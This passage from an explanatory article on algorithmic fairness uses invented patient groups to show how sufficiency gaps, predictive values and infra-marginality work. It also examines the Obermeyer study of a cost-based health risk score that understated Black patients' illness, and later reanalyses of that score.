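Gaebler and Goel offer a second check, comparing the share of each group that is selected. If the hospital's model flags a smaller share of one group than of another, and its flagged patients from the first group are more often ill, the first group has faced a stricter threshold. Their proof assumes that, as true risk rises, the proportion of people at that risk who belong to a given group either never falls or never rises. They found this assumption approximately true in data on lending, reoffending, police searches and bar exams.

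The second check can change the conclusion. Gaebler and Goel examined 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies. Success rates alone suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than they did Black people. The combined test suggested discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and was inconclusive in nearly all the others.

The combined test is inconclusive for groups A and B because the model flags 20% of each. The equal shares are still slightly suspicious, because group B has 260 severely ill patients and group A has 160, and under Gaebler and Goel's assumption a single risk threshold would have flagged more of group B. However, that assumption fails in the example with the perfect score, where the groups alternate as risk rises. Everyone with a risk of 0.05 is in group A, everyone at 0.15 is in group B, everyone at 0.60 is in group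 A, and everyone at 0.70 is in group B. Counts of labels and outcomes cannot show whether the assumption holds, so an analyst needs the scores or, better, an independent estimate of risk.

The test can also fail when one group is easier to predict than another. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Gaebler and Goel describe a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 38% of one group and 50% of the other, and 67% of the borrowers in the first group repay, compared with 62% in the second. The first group's chances of repaying are more spread out, which makes good and bad risks easier to tell apart, but the test would wrongly indicate that the bank set a stricter bar for that group. The false omission rate could help here, because applicants refused in the first group would probably have repaid less often than those refused in the second, which is the pattern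 of a more accurate label. The bank never observes whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, but a hospital can follow up its low-risk patients.

Real figures can be ambiguous. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* reports results for patients flagged as being in the top 1% of predicted risk. With one of its three methods for filling in missing data, 9 of 330 flagged Black patients had the cancer (2.7%), compared with 28 of 1,414 flagged white patients (2.0%). The reported sensitivities imply that the model missed about 27 cases among Black patients and 87 among white patients. If the flagged patients are 1% of each group, as the counts suggest, the false omission rates are roughly 0.08% for Black patients and 0.06% for white patients.

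Black patients therefore had more cancer under both labels, the same pattern as group B. The model was also worst calibrated for them, which fits with an error in the score. But their base rate was also higher, about 0.11% compared with 0.08%, which could produce the pattern without any error. Nine detected cases are too few to say much about the size of the difference.

### What follows from a small gap

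The sufficiency gap is half the sum of two absolute differences, so neither difference can be more than twice the gap. A gap of 0 rules out the inequality in the healthcare example, and a gap of 0.02 limits the difference in false omission rates to 0.04. Two papers make broader claims than the formula supports. Shui and colleagues say that if the gap is small, "the racial discrimination will be remedied", and Zhao and colleagues say that a small value indicates that discrimination "is addressed".

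When the outcome is rare, the gap can be small even if one group's rate is several times the other's. In the pulse oximeter figures, the rate for Black patients was more than three times the rate for white patients, but this difference would add only about 0.04 to a sufficiency gap.

The example concludes from unequal false omission rates that the label underestimates illness more in one group, but equal rates wouldn't show that the disadvantaged group is now getting the care it needs. Suppose the hospital became much stricter with group A and flagged only 20 of its patients, 14 of them severely ill. Group A's PPV would rise to 0.70 and its false omission rate to about 0.15, matching group B's. The gap would fall almost to 0, but the hospital would miss 146 severely ill patients in group A instead of 40, and would still miss 120 in group B.

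## What did the study behind the healthcare example find?

In October 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients who had the same score on a widely used commercial risk tool. Health systems used the score to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted what each patient's care would cost, and health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

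By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. PBS (2019) reported that they used this one for about 100 million. The paper doesn't name the product, but a news story carried by MarketBeat (2019) reported that Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, had acknowledged the software was its own.

### The hospital, the patients and the score

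The researchers studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All had health insurance and were in risk-based contracts, under which a provider's income depends partly on what its patients' care costs. The sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white and no other race. Many appear in more than one year, so the analysis covers about 100,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient's record for one calendar year).

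Each year's score came from the previous year's insurance claims, which list a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The score did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the care programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information about each patient and considered whether the programme would help.

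| Average per patient-year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Score percentile | 50 | 52 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more and their average score was just slightly higher. Their scores were low only relative to how ill they were, so Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* was wrong to state that Black patients tended to receive lower scores.

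Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who scored above the 97th percentile. Roughly 4.5% of Black patient-years and 2.8% of white ones were therefore above that threshold. An audit for independence, which compares these two shares, would have suggested that the score favoured Black patients.

### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues instead asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally healthy:

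E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Here H is a measure of health, R is the risk score and E denotes an average. The condition resembles sufficiency, but it compares average health, whereas sufficiency for a yes-or-no outcome compares probabilities.

The study's main measure was the number of active chronic conditions, such as hypertension, diabetes and kidney failure. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3% before rounding. Black patients also had more conditions than white patients at lower scores.

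A count of conditions misses undiagnosed illness, so the researchers also looked at laboratory tests and vital signs for five common problems: high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure, high cholesterol and anaemia. Black patients were less healthy on all five at the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers extrapolated from other studies, rather than counting deaths at the hospital, to estimate that these two differences imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

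The care programme could have complicated the comparison by improving the health of the patients it enrolled. The researchers ran several checks, which ruled out a large effect. Only 1.3% of patient-years came from enrolled patients, which also limits how much the programme could have changed the averages.

### How the researchers reached 46.5%

In the study's best-known result, a simulation that removed the disparity raised the share of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers compared the number of chronic conditions in a white patient above the 97th percentile and a Black patient below it. If the Black patient was sicker, that patient took the white patient's place. They repeated this until the two patients were equally ill. About 3,000 patient-years were above the threshold, so this rise means that roughly 860 places went from white patients to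 Black patients.

The simulation measures how large the disparity was at the threshold, but it does not predict what a better score would achieve. It uses the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody could know in advance. It also moves places in only one direction, so a very sick white patient just below the threshold never gains a place, even if a much healthier patient of either race is above it. The 46.5% figure is therefore not the share of Black patients among the sickest 3%, although PBS described it roughly that way.

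The researchers trained a new model to predict chronic conditions, and 26.7% of the patients in its top 3% were Black. This figure is a better guide to what changing the model could do, though it comes from the same hospital's data and the researchers' own model.

The phrase "given extra help" could also mislead, because the 17.7% refers to patients whom the score automatically identified for the programme, and many of them never enrolled.

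### Accurate about cost, misleading about illness

The score was designed to predict the total cost of a patient's care in the coming year. Outsiders can seldom see what a commercial product is designed to predict, but the researchers could. Black and white patients with the same score had nearly the same average costs. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, a difference of 3%. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059, a difference of 4%.

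Black patients tended to be sicker than White patients whose care cost the same. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients' care. The specific conditions patients had explain only part of this difference, which was still $1,144 among patients with the same ones.

As a simplified example, suppose that each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a white patient's yearly costs, and that a Black patient with the same conditions costs $1,800 less in total. At a predicted cost of $10,000, a white patient would have 5 conditions and a Black patient would have 5.9, because 5.9 × $2,000 − $1,800 = $10,000. Both would get the same score, and the cost prediction would be exactly right for both, but the Black patient would be sicker. A more accurate cost forecast would not help, because the error comes from treating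 cost as a measure of illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the lower spending. Poverty can keep even insured people from getting care, for example because they lack transport, child care or time off work. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or a lack of trust between patients and doctors. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Consistent with this account, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which often follow when earlier treatment has failed or never took place.

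Leaving race out of the score could not prevent the problem, because the costs already reflected unequal access to care. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints a 2020 essay by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus that uses the study to argue for causal models, which describe how each quantity influences the others. Kusner and Loftus argue that if the data do not record access to care, a developer must work out how access affects costs and how ethnicity affects access.

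Cost was still an understandable choice. Obermeyer told Scientific American that it summarises a patient's needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Saving money was also one of the programme's goals. The choice was standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used tools, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

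### One set of labels, two sufficiency gaps

The sufficiency gap also depends on the outcome used to check the labels. Groups A and B had a gap of 0.10 when the outcome was severe illness. Suppose the hospital also records which patients have high costs over the next year. In group A, 130 of the 200 patients labelled high risk have high costs, as do 40 of the 800 labelled low risk. In group B, the numbers are 134 and 48.

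| Outcome | PPV, group A | PPV, group B | NPV, group A | NPV, group B | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cost | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.015 |
| Severe illness | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Every patient has the same label in both rows. An analyst with only billing data would report a gap of 0.015 and might conclude that the label means the same thing for both groups. With medical records, the same analyst would report a gap of 0.10. The right outcome to use depends on what the label is for, so the formula cannot determine it. A programme meant for sick patients needs a label that reflects sickness.

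Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, analysed a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential patient records. They split patients into high and low groups at the 55th percentile, once by cost and once by number of chronic conditions. They found high costs among 37% of patients with few conditions and low costs among 38% of those with many. These figures show that cost was an unreliable guide to illness for patients in general, but they can't be used to measure the size of a sufficiency gap because Guerdan and colleagues did not separate them by race.

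The relationship also differed for people already in the care programme. Among 452 enrolled patient-years, 64% of those with few conditions had high costs, and only 13% of those with many conditions had low costs. Closer supervision may lead to more tests and treatment, which would raise costs for the same illness. The hospital did not choose participants at random, so other differences between the patients could also explain the pattern. If supervision is the reason, a score trained on cost will tend to give people high ranks partly because they already receive extra care.

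### How the two-label example simplifies the study

The example from Shui and colleagues has two labels and a yes-or-no illness. But the hospital in the original study had two thresholds, which divided patients into three bands, and the researchers compared average numbers of conditions across the whole range of scores. They did not report PPVs, NPVs or a sufficiency gap. Calculating the gap would require choosing a threshold and deciding how many conditions count as severe illness, and different choices would give different gaps.

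The study makes the inequality in the example likely but does not prove it. A group can have a higher average number of conditions and still have fewer severely ill members. For example, if one patient in ten in one group has ten conditions and the rest have none, that group's average is 1.0. If two in ten in another group have three conditions and the rest have none, the average is only 0.6, but the share of patients with at least three is twice as high. Such a reversal is unlikely here because Black patients were sicker on several measures and across the range of scores. Still, the figures of 4.8 and 3.8 are average numbers of conditions, not error rates for a label.

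### Training on a different outcome

Machine-learning researchers often call the outcome a model learns to predict its "label", so Obermeyer and colleagues describe the problem as label choice bias. Calling this outcome the target avoids confusion with the high-risk label.

The researchers trained three models in the same way on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total cost. The second predicted avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, because care programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions active that year. None of the models used race.

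| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models predicted its own target best but also predicted the others reasonably well. The models differed much more in which patients they selected. Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions reduced the share of costs in the top 3% by 4.4 percentage points and almost doubled the proportion of patients in that group who were Black. A developer who compared only the models' overall accuracy could see the choice of target as a minor technical detail.

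The table reports who was selected. A model could select more Black patients while still underestimating their illness, so a higher share of Black patients does not by itself show that the new scores mean the same thing for both races.

Doctors did little to correct the original score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had kept the enrolment rate at each score but chosen patients at random, the share would have been 18.3%. The researchers interpret the difference as a small correction by doctors, but it is far from statistically significant (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. These simulations could not account for everything that affects enrolment, such as a patient's circumstances or a doctor's personal knowledge of the patient.

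### The manufacturer's response

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the manufacturer then tried changing the target to an index that combined health and cost, without changing the sample, the predictors or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement on this measure was to be expected, because the new index partly predicted health, but the experiment shows that the manufacturer could remove most of the disparity without using race or a special fairness technique. The 84% reduction comes from a trial on existing data, before any change to patients' care. In 2019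 the researchers were working with the company, unpaid, to include better measures of health in a future version.

In the same week, on 25 October 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology, which quotes the letter and identifies the product as Impact Pro. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* adds that the officials called the discriminatory results unlawful in New York, whether or not anyone had intended them.

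UnitedHealth thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, but the researchers objected to using predicted cost as a measure of illness. The company also said that hospitals should combine the score with other information, especially the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, made a similar point to Fierce Healthcare, asking whether the fault lay in the tool or in how people used it. She noted that the study covered only one academic medical centre.

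The manufacturer found the same pattern in its own analysis of millions of patients across the country, which largely resolves the concern that the study covered a single centre. It is less clear how hospitals used the score. At the hospital studied, doctors' involvement hardly changed the programme's racial mix, but other hospitals may have relied on the score less.

### Later evidence on cost-based scores

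The pattern also appears outside Optum's product. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) examined a nationally representative survey of Americans. Among the 10% of each race with the highest medical expenses, Black people were in worse health than white people. Models trained on the survey to predict high expenses reproduced the disparity, and simple methods for reducing bias made it smaller.

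In a summary, the Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2020) reports that the news organisation STAT found similar problems in several algorithms at hospitals across the country. The institute adds that the algorithms kept low-income Black and Hispanic patients from services that less sick white patients routinely received.

A developer who has only cost data may still be able to reduce the problem. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the synthetic data to train simple and complex models on future cost, then tested how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It concludes that leaving out some predictors can make a cost-trained score both more accurate about illness and more equitable. This can happen if a predictor reflects access to care more than illness. Past spending, for instance, may help forecast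 future spending while making people who struggle to see a doctor look healthier than they are.

### The 2026 reanalysis

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, estimated how far the commercial score understated illness for each race. They used the same synthetic dataset of 48,784 patient-years, 11% of them from Black patients. They first converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, using a curve that never falls as the score rises. The conversion is their own interpretation of the score, since hospitals received no such prediction.

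Across all patients, the converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, close to the actual average of 1.36. But it under-predicted Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients' (interval 0.47 to 0.82). In the original records, Black patients had an average of 0.70 more conditions than white patients, so this shortfall suggests that the score captured very little of the difference.

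For a model trained on the number of conditions, the figure was 0.13 (interval 0.01 to 0.25). The commercial score and the new model differ in more than their target, so the drop from 0.65 to 0.13 doesn't isolate the effect of changing the target. Modenesi and colleagues therefore trained two models of the same type on the same predictors, one to predict cost and the other to predict conditions. The racial difference was 0.47 conditions larger for the cost model (interval 0.35 to 0.58), so most of the disparity came from the choice of target, as Obermeyer and colleagues had argued.

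These figures are averages over all the scores each group received. They are closer to a signed version of Liu and colleagues' measure for a single group than to a sufficiency gap. They are measured in numbers of conditions, so they can exceed 1.

Modenesi and colleagues also sorted patients into five sets with similar medical histories. In the set with hypertension and many earlier conditions, which covered a third of patient-years, the score under-predicted by 0.78 conditions on average. It over-predicted in the other four, which is why it looked accurate overall. The under-predicted set contained 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of white ones, so Black patients were more exposed to an error that affected both races. Within that set, the score also under-predicted Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. Adjusting the score for everyone with this kind of medical history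 would fix the shared error but leave the racial difference within the set.

The intervals are probably too narrow for real patients. The synthetic records preserve the main statistical patterns of the originals but do not link each patient's records across years, and the intervals leave out the uncertainty from the original sample. The true racial differences would be larger than 0.65 and 0.13 if doctors missed more illness in Black patients than in white patients.

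The cost model also over-predicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a difference that a comparison by race alone would miss. It was larger than the difference between Black and white patients. The model trained on conditions showed no detectable difference between women and men.

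## Why can an accurate risk score still have a sufficiency gap?

The commercial score in the hospital study misjudged how ill Black patients were, but a score that gives every patient's true risk can also have a sufficiency gap, as the example of groups A and B showed. With such a score, a group's PPV is the average risk of its patients at or above the threshold. If one group's high-risk patients are mostly just above the threshold and another group's are mostly far above it, their PPVs will differ.

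Groups D and E each have 1,000 invented patients, and each patient's score equals their true risk of severe illness.

| Score and true risk | Patients in group D | Patients in group E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 400 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model labels 500 patients in each group high risk. The expected results are:

| | Group D | Group E |
|---|---|---|
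| Severely ill among 500 labelled high risk | 240 + 90 = 330 | 60 + 360 = 420 |
| Severely ill among 500 labelled low risk | 50 | 50 |
| PPV | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| NPV | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Sufficiency gap = ½ × (0.18 + 0) = 0.09

The score is calibrated within both group D and group E. In each group, for example, 60% of the patients who score 0.6 are severely ill. The groups differ only in how many patients have each score. Their NPVs match because everyone below the threshold has the same risk.

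Group E has a higher base rate than group D (0.47 compared with 0.38), but a sufficiency gap can also arise when base rates are equal. A group F with 650 patients at 0.1 and 350 at 0.9 would have 380 severely ill patients, the same number as group D, but its PPV would be 0.90. The gap between D and F would be 0.12, larger than the gap between D and E.

### Why a threshold can undo sufficiency

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, state the general result that even true probabilities violate predictive parity after thresholding. They use "predictive parity" in the stricter sense of predictive-value parity.

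If scores satisfy independence or separation, the labels produced by a threshold do too. Under independence, scores have the same distribution in both groups, so any threshold flags the same share of each. Under separation, scores have the same distribution among the ill patients of both groups, and likewise among the healthy ones, so any threshold produces equal error rates. Sufficiency fixes how often people with a given score are ill, but not how many people have that score. Because a threshold groups many scores under one label, the share of people with that label who are ill also depends on how many people have each score.

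A gap is typical but not inevitable, since two groups with the same mix of scores on each side of the threshold would have equal predictive values. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) likewise concludes that no single threshold can *in general* guarantee equal PPVs or equal NPVs. According to Baumann and colleagues, confusion arose because some researchers reported that ordinary training satisfies sufficiency, while others reported that calibrated scores can have unequal PPVs. Both can be true because the first claim is about scores and the second is about labels.

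Benger and Ligett calibrated real FICO credit scores separately for white and Black borrowers, then applied the most accurate yes-or-no rule, with repayment as the positive outcome. The PPV was 0.91 for white borrowers and 0.79 for Black borrowers, and the false omission rates were 0.20 and 0.13, respectively, which gives a sufficiency gap of 0.095. Even though the score was calibrated for both groups, white borrowers repaid more often after either label, a pattern that could suggest the label underestimates their creditworthiness.

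### The problem of infra-marginality

Economists call this problem infra-marginality. People at the margin are those a slightly stricter threshold would exclude, while infra-marginal people score well above the threshold. Whether a hospital holds two groups to the same standard depends on the risk at the margin, but PPV averages the risk of everyone above the threshold. Simoiu and colleagues credit Ian Ayres with the first detailed discussion of the problem in outcome tests, in 2002.

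A hypothetical example of police searches shows how an accurate risk score can still have a sufficiency gap. Suppose that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. Their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers, so an outcome test would wrongly suggest that they search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

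Pierson (2020), in *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests*, adapts this example to medicine. In this version, COVID-19 infects 50% of white patients with symptoms, 75% of Black patients with symptoms, and 5% of patients without symptoms. If doctors test everyone with at least a 10% chance of infection, the tests will be positive more often for Black patients. An analyst might conclude that doctors test too few Black patients, even though doctors apply the same rule to both groups.

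A possible innocent explanation may still be wrong. Pierson also analysed real testing data from Indiana, using a statistical model that estimates the thresholds and the groups' risk distributions together. Black and Hispanic residents generally had to be at higher risk than white residents of the same county to get a test. Many records lacked race or ethnicity, but the conclusion held under three ways of handling the data.

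Simoiu and colleagues show that search and success rates may not even reveal which group faces the stricter threshold. In their example, officers search 71% of one group, with 39% of searches succeeding, and 64% of another, with 44% succeeding. These rates could result from thresholds of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second, or from thresholds of 30% and 25%, which would reverse the direction of the discrimination. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), which concerns LinkedIn, makes a similar point about hiring. The average performance of an employer's hires depends on both the hiring standard and the distribution of qualifications, which an auditor often cannot observe.

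### Unequal performance from the best possible model

A gap in labels therefore does not by itself prove that a score is biased. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, make a broader argument about disaggregated evaluation, which measures a model's performance separately for each subgroup. Groups often differ in exposure to the social causes of illness, so their risks have different distributions, and a model that predicts as well as possible for every group will usually still perform differently across them. These differences are not necessarily evidence of unfairness, though analysts commonly treat them that way.

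Pfohl and colleagues analysed six ways in which groups can differ. For example, two groups might have different symptoms but the same risk for given symptoms, or the same symptoms but different risks. Optimal prediction did not guarantee equal performance in any of the six cases. When a model predicts as well as possible within each group, the remaining differences in performance come from differences in the distribution of risk scores. More data would not remove them. A larger sample from groups D and E would only make the estimates of their PPVs, 0.66 and 0.84, more precise.

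*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that differences in measures such as PPV reflect the shapes of the risk distributions more than the quality of decisions. If the costs and benefits of a decision are the same for everyone, the best choice for each person depends only on that person's risk, so everyone should face the same threshold. If extra care is worthwhile for anyone with at least a 50% risk, the hospital has made the right decision for every patient in groups D and E.

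The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a similar argument with coins, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises. Each person holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. This procedure seems fair, but Hedden shows it can violate most of the statistical criteria he considers. If groups D and E held coins with chances of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 in different proportions, a prediction of heads could be right 66% of the time in one group and 84% in the other.

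A patient's risk, unlike a coin's, depends on what the hospital has measured. Suppose a new blood test could divide the 400 group D patients scored at 0.6 into 200 at 0.3 and 200 at 0.9. The old scores were accurate given the old information, but with the new scores group D's PPV would rise from 0.66 to 0.90 and its NPV would fall from 0.90 to 0.84. Group D's scores might have clustered at 0.6 because the hospital knew less about those patients. That could be unfair even though the hospital had estimated everyone's risk correctly from the information it had.

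### Why the difference still matters to a doctor

Whatever causes the gap, people who see only the label still receive unequal information. As with groups A and B, a doctor who relies on the overall rate, here 75%, will misjudge the flagged patients in both groups, this time by nine percentage points on average.

This does no harm if every flagged patient gets the same care. But suppose the hospital has only 500 places for the 1,000 flagged patients. The number of severely ill patients who get a place depends on what the person choosing them knows:

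| Information used | Patients chosen | Severely ill among them |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 500 flagged patients at random | 375 |
| Label and group | All 500 flagged patients in group E | 420 |
| Score | All 500 patients with a score of 0.9 | 450 |

Using the label and the group reaches more ill patients than using the label alone, but it gives places to 100 group E patients with a risk of 0.6 ahead of 100 group D patients with a risk of 0.9. Using the score avoids this. The score needs no correction, because the hospital lost the information when it reduced the score to a label.

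### Calibration curves by group

Labels alone cannot identify the cause of a gap. If the score wrongly gave 0.6 to 100 of the group E patients with a true risk of 0.9, they would still be above the threshold, so every label and the gap of 0.09 would stay the same. An analyst needs the scores to tell this case from the original one.

A calibration curve plots how often people with each score have the outcome. In the original example, the curves for groups D and E coincide. With the understated scores, 150 of the 200 group E patients who score 0.6 are severely ill, so group E's curve is at 75% for that score, while group D's is at 60%.

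Corbett-Davies and Goel found this kind of difference in the COMPAS data. Among defendants with a score of 7, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so the score overstated women's risk relative to men's.

Most scores take many values, so analysts group them into bands. A wide band can recreate the sufficiency gap. If one band covered every score from 0.5 to 1, the two groups would have outcome rates of 66% and 84% even with the accurate score, which might look like miscalibration. Comparing each group's outcome rate with its own average score in the band avoids this mistake. Narrow bands also reduce the gap, but they contain fewer patients, so their outcome rates vary more by chance. Among 100 patients with a true risk of 0.6, chance could easily produce an outcome rate of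 55% or 65%.

An audit can also miss a real disparity. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of how clinical fairness audits fail, points out that an audit that finds nothing looks the same whether there is no disparity, it examined the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Modenesi and colleagues audited two models that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and found no detectable overall error in either. Yet both models underestimated the probability of fluid by 23 to 28 percentage points in one set of similar images, 3% of the total, and overestimated it by 5 to 8 points in another.

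Calibration also doesn't show that a score uses all the relevant information. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the score is calibrated for both groups. The bank could still use it to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. A score that gives everyone their group's average is an extreme case. If every group D patient scored 0.38, the hospital would flag nobody in the group and miss all 380 severely ill patients.

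Treatment can also create a sufficiency gap. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, note that a score can lead to care that prevents the outcome it predicted, which makes an accurate score appear too high. Suppose extra care halves the risk of severe illness, and all of group D's flagged patients receive it but none of group E's do. Among flagged patients with a score of 0.6, 30% in group D would then become severely ill, compared with 60% in group E.

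Neher and Wolfson therefore compare scores with estimates of what would have happened without treatment. They combine a model of untreated patients' outcomes with a model of who receives treatment, and the estimates are reliable in large samples if at least one of the two models is correct. This method requires hospital records of who was treated. A calibration curve can also check a score only against the recorded outcome, so a score based on cost can pass the check while understating illness.

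### Outcomes near the threshold

An analyst can avoid averaging over infra-marginal patients by comparing only those close to the threshold. In groups D and E, the flagged patients closest to the threshold have a score of 0.6. With accurate scores, 60% of these patients in each group are severely ill. With the understated scores, 60% are severely ill in group D and 75% in group E, so these group E patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

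This comparison directly tests whether the groups face the same standard, but it uses few patients and misses errors elsewhere on the scale. If the score were wrong only near 0.9, outcomes near 0.5 would look normal. Patients just below the threshold can be especially useful because the care programme has not changed their outcomes.

The comparison is harder when people make the decisions and leave no score. Gaebler and Goel describe a solution that works when cases reach decision makers more or less at random. Suppose a strict doctor refers 20 of every 100 patients, 14 of whom are severely ill, and a lenient doctor refers 30, 18 of whom are severely ill. If the lenient doctor refers everyone the strict one would, the 10 additional patients are the marginal ones, and 4 of them are severely ill. An analyst can calculate this rate, here 40%, for each group and compare the results. The method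 requires records of each doctor's decisions, and many hospitals do not assign patients nearly at random.

### Comparing risk distributions

Pfohl and colleagues propose adjusting for differences in score distribution by reweighting the whole population to match a subgroup's distribution before comparing performance. The same method can be used to compare two groups. Of group E's flagged patients, 20% score 0.6 and 80% score 0.9. Reweighting group D's flagged patients to the same mix gives them a PPV of 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.84. This equals group E's PPV, so the difference in score distribution explains the whole PPV gap.

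With the understated scores, 40% of group E's flagged patients score 0.6 and 60% score 0.9. With this mix, group D's PPV would be 0.78, while group E's is still 0.84. The remaining difference of 0.06 comes from the error in the scores. Its size depends on which group's mix is used, so reweighting group E to match group D would leave a difference of 0.12, because a larger share of group D's flagged patients have the score at which the error occurs.

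This adjustment tests whether the score satisfies sufficiency, so a crude score can pass it, as the average of 0.38 would. An analyst needs evidence beyond the score to find the actual risk distributions. Gaebler and Goel note that researchers can estimate each group's distribution from detailed individual records, but these are often unavailable. Threshold tests, such as the one Pierson used, need only counts of decisions and outcomes, but their results depend on the assumed shape of the distributions, which the data alone cannot determine.

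All of these checks can fail if some patients are missing from the data. Suppose a third of group D's severely ill patients go to another hospital and are not in the data. Of every 100 group D patients with a score of 0.6, the data would include 40 who were severely ill and 40 who were not. The accurate score of 0.6 would appear to overestimate their risk, because only 50% of the recorded patients were severely ill. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that when data are unrepresentative, neither comparing subgroups' performance nor adjusting for their scores is reliable without explicit assumptions about how people came to be included.

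## Can groups have equal predictive values and equal error rates?

When two groups have different base rates, a yes-or-no label can have the same predictive values and the same error rates in both only if it is right for everyone or wrong for everyone. So no realistic model can satisfy both sufficiency and separation for these groups. The conflict follows from arithmetic, so a different training method cannot remove it, although a more accurate model reduces it.

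### From error rates to predictive values

Bayes' rule converts error rates into predictive values. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. The model correctly flags a share TPR × p of the group and wrongly flags a share FPR × (1 − p), so:

PPV = TPR × p / [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)]

The same reasoning for patients labelled low risk gives:

NPV = (1 − FPR) × (1 − p) / [(1 − FPR) × (1 − p) + (1 − TPR) × p]

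Groups A and B have base rates of 0.16 and 0.26. Suppose the hospital adopts a new model with a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in both groups, so separation holds exactly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, labelled high risk | 0.75 × 160 = 120 | 0.75 × 260 = 195 |
| Not severely ill, labelled high risk | 0.10 × 840 = 84 | 0.10 × 740 = 74 |
| Severely ill, labelled low risk | 40 | 65 |
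| Not severely ill, labelled low risk | 756 | 666 |
| PPV | 120 / 204 = 0.59 | 195 / 269 = 0.72 |
| NPV | 756 / 796 = 0.95 | 666 / 731 = 0.91 |

Sufficiency gap = ½ × (0.137 + 0.039) ≈ 0.09

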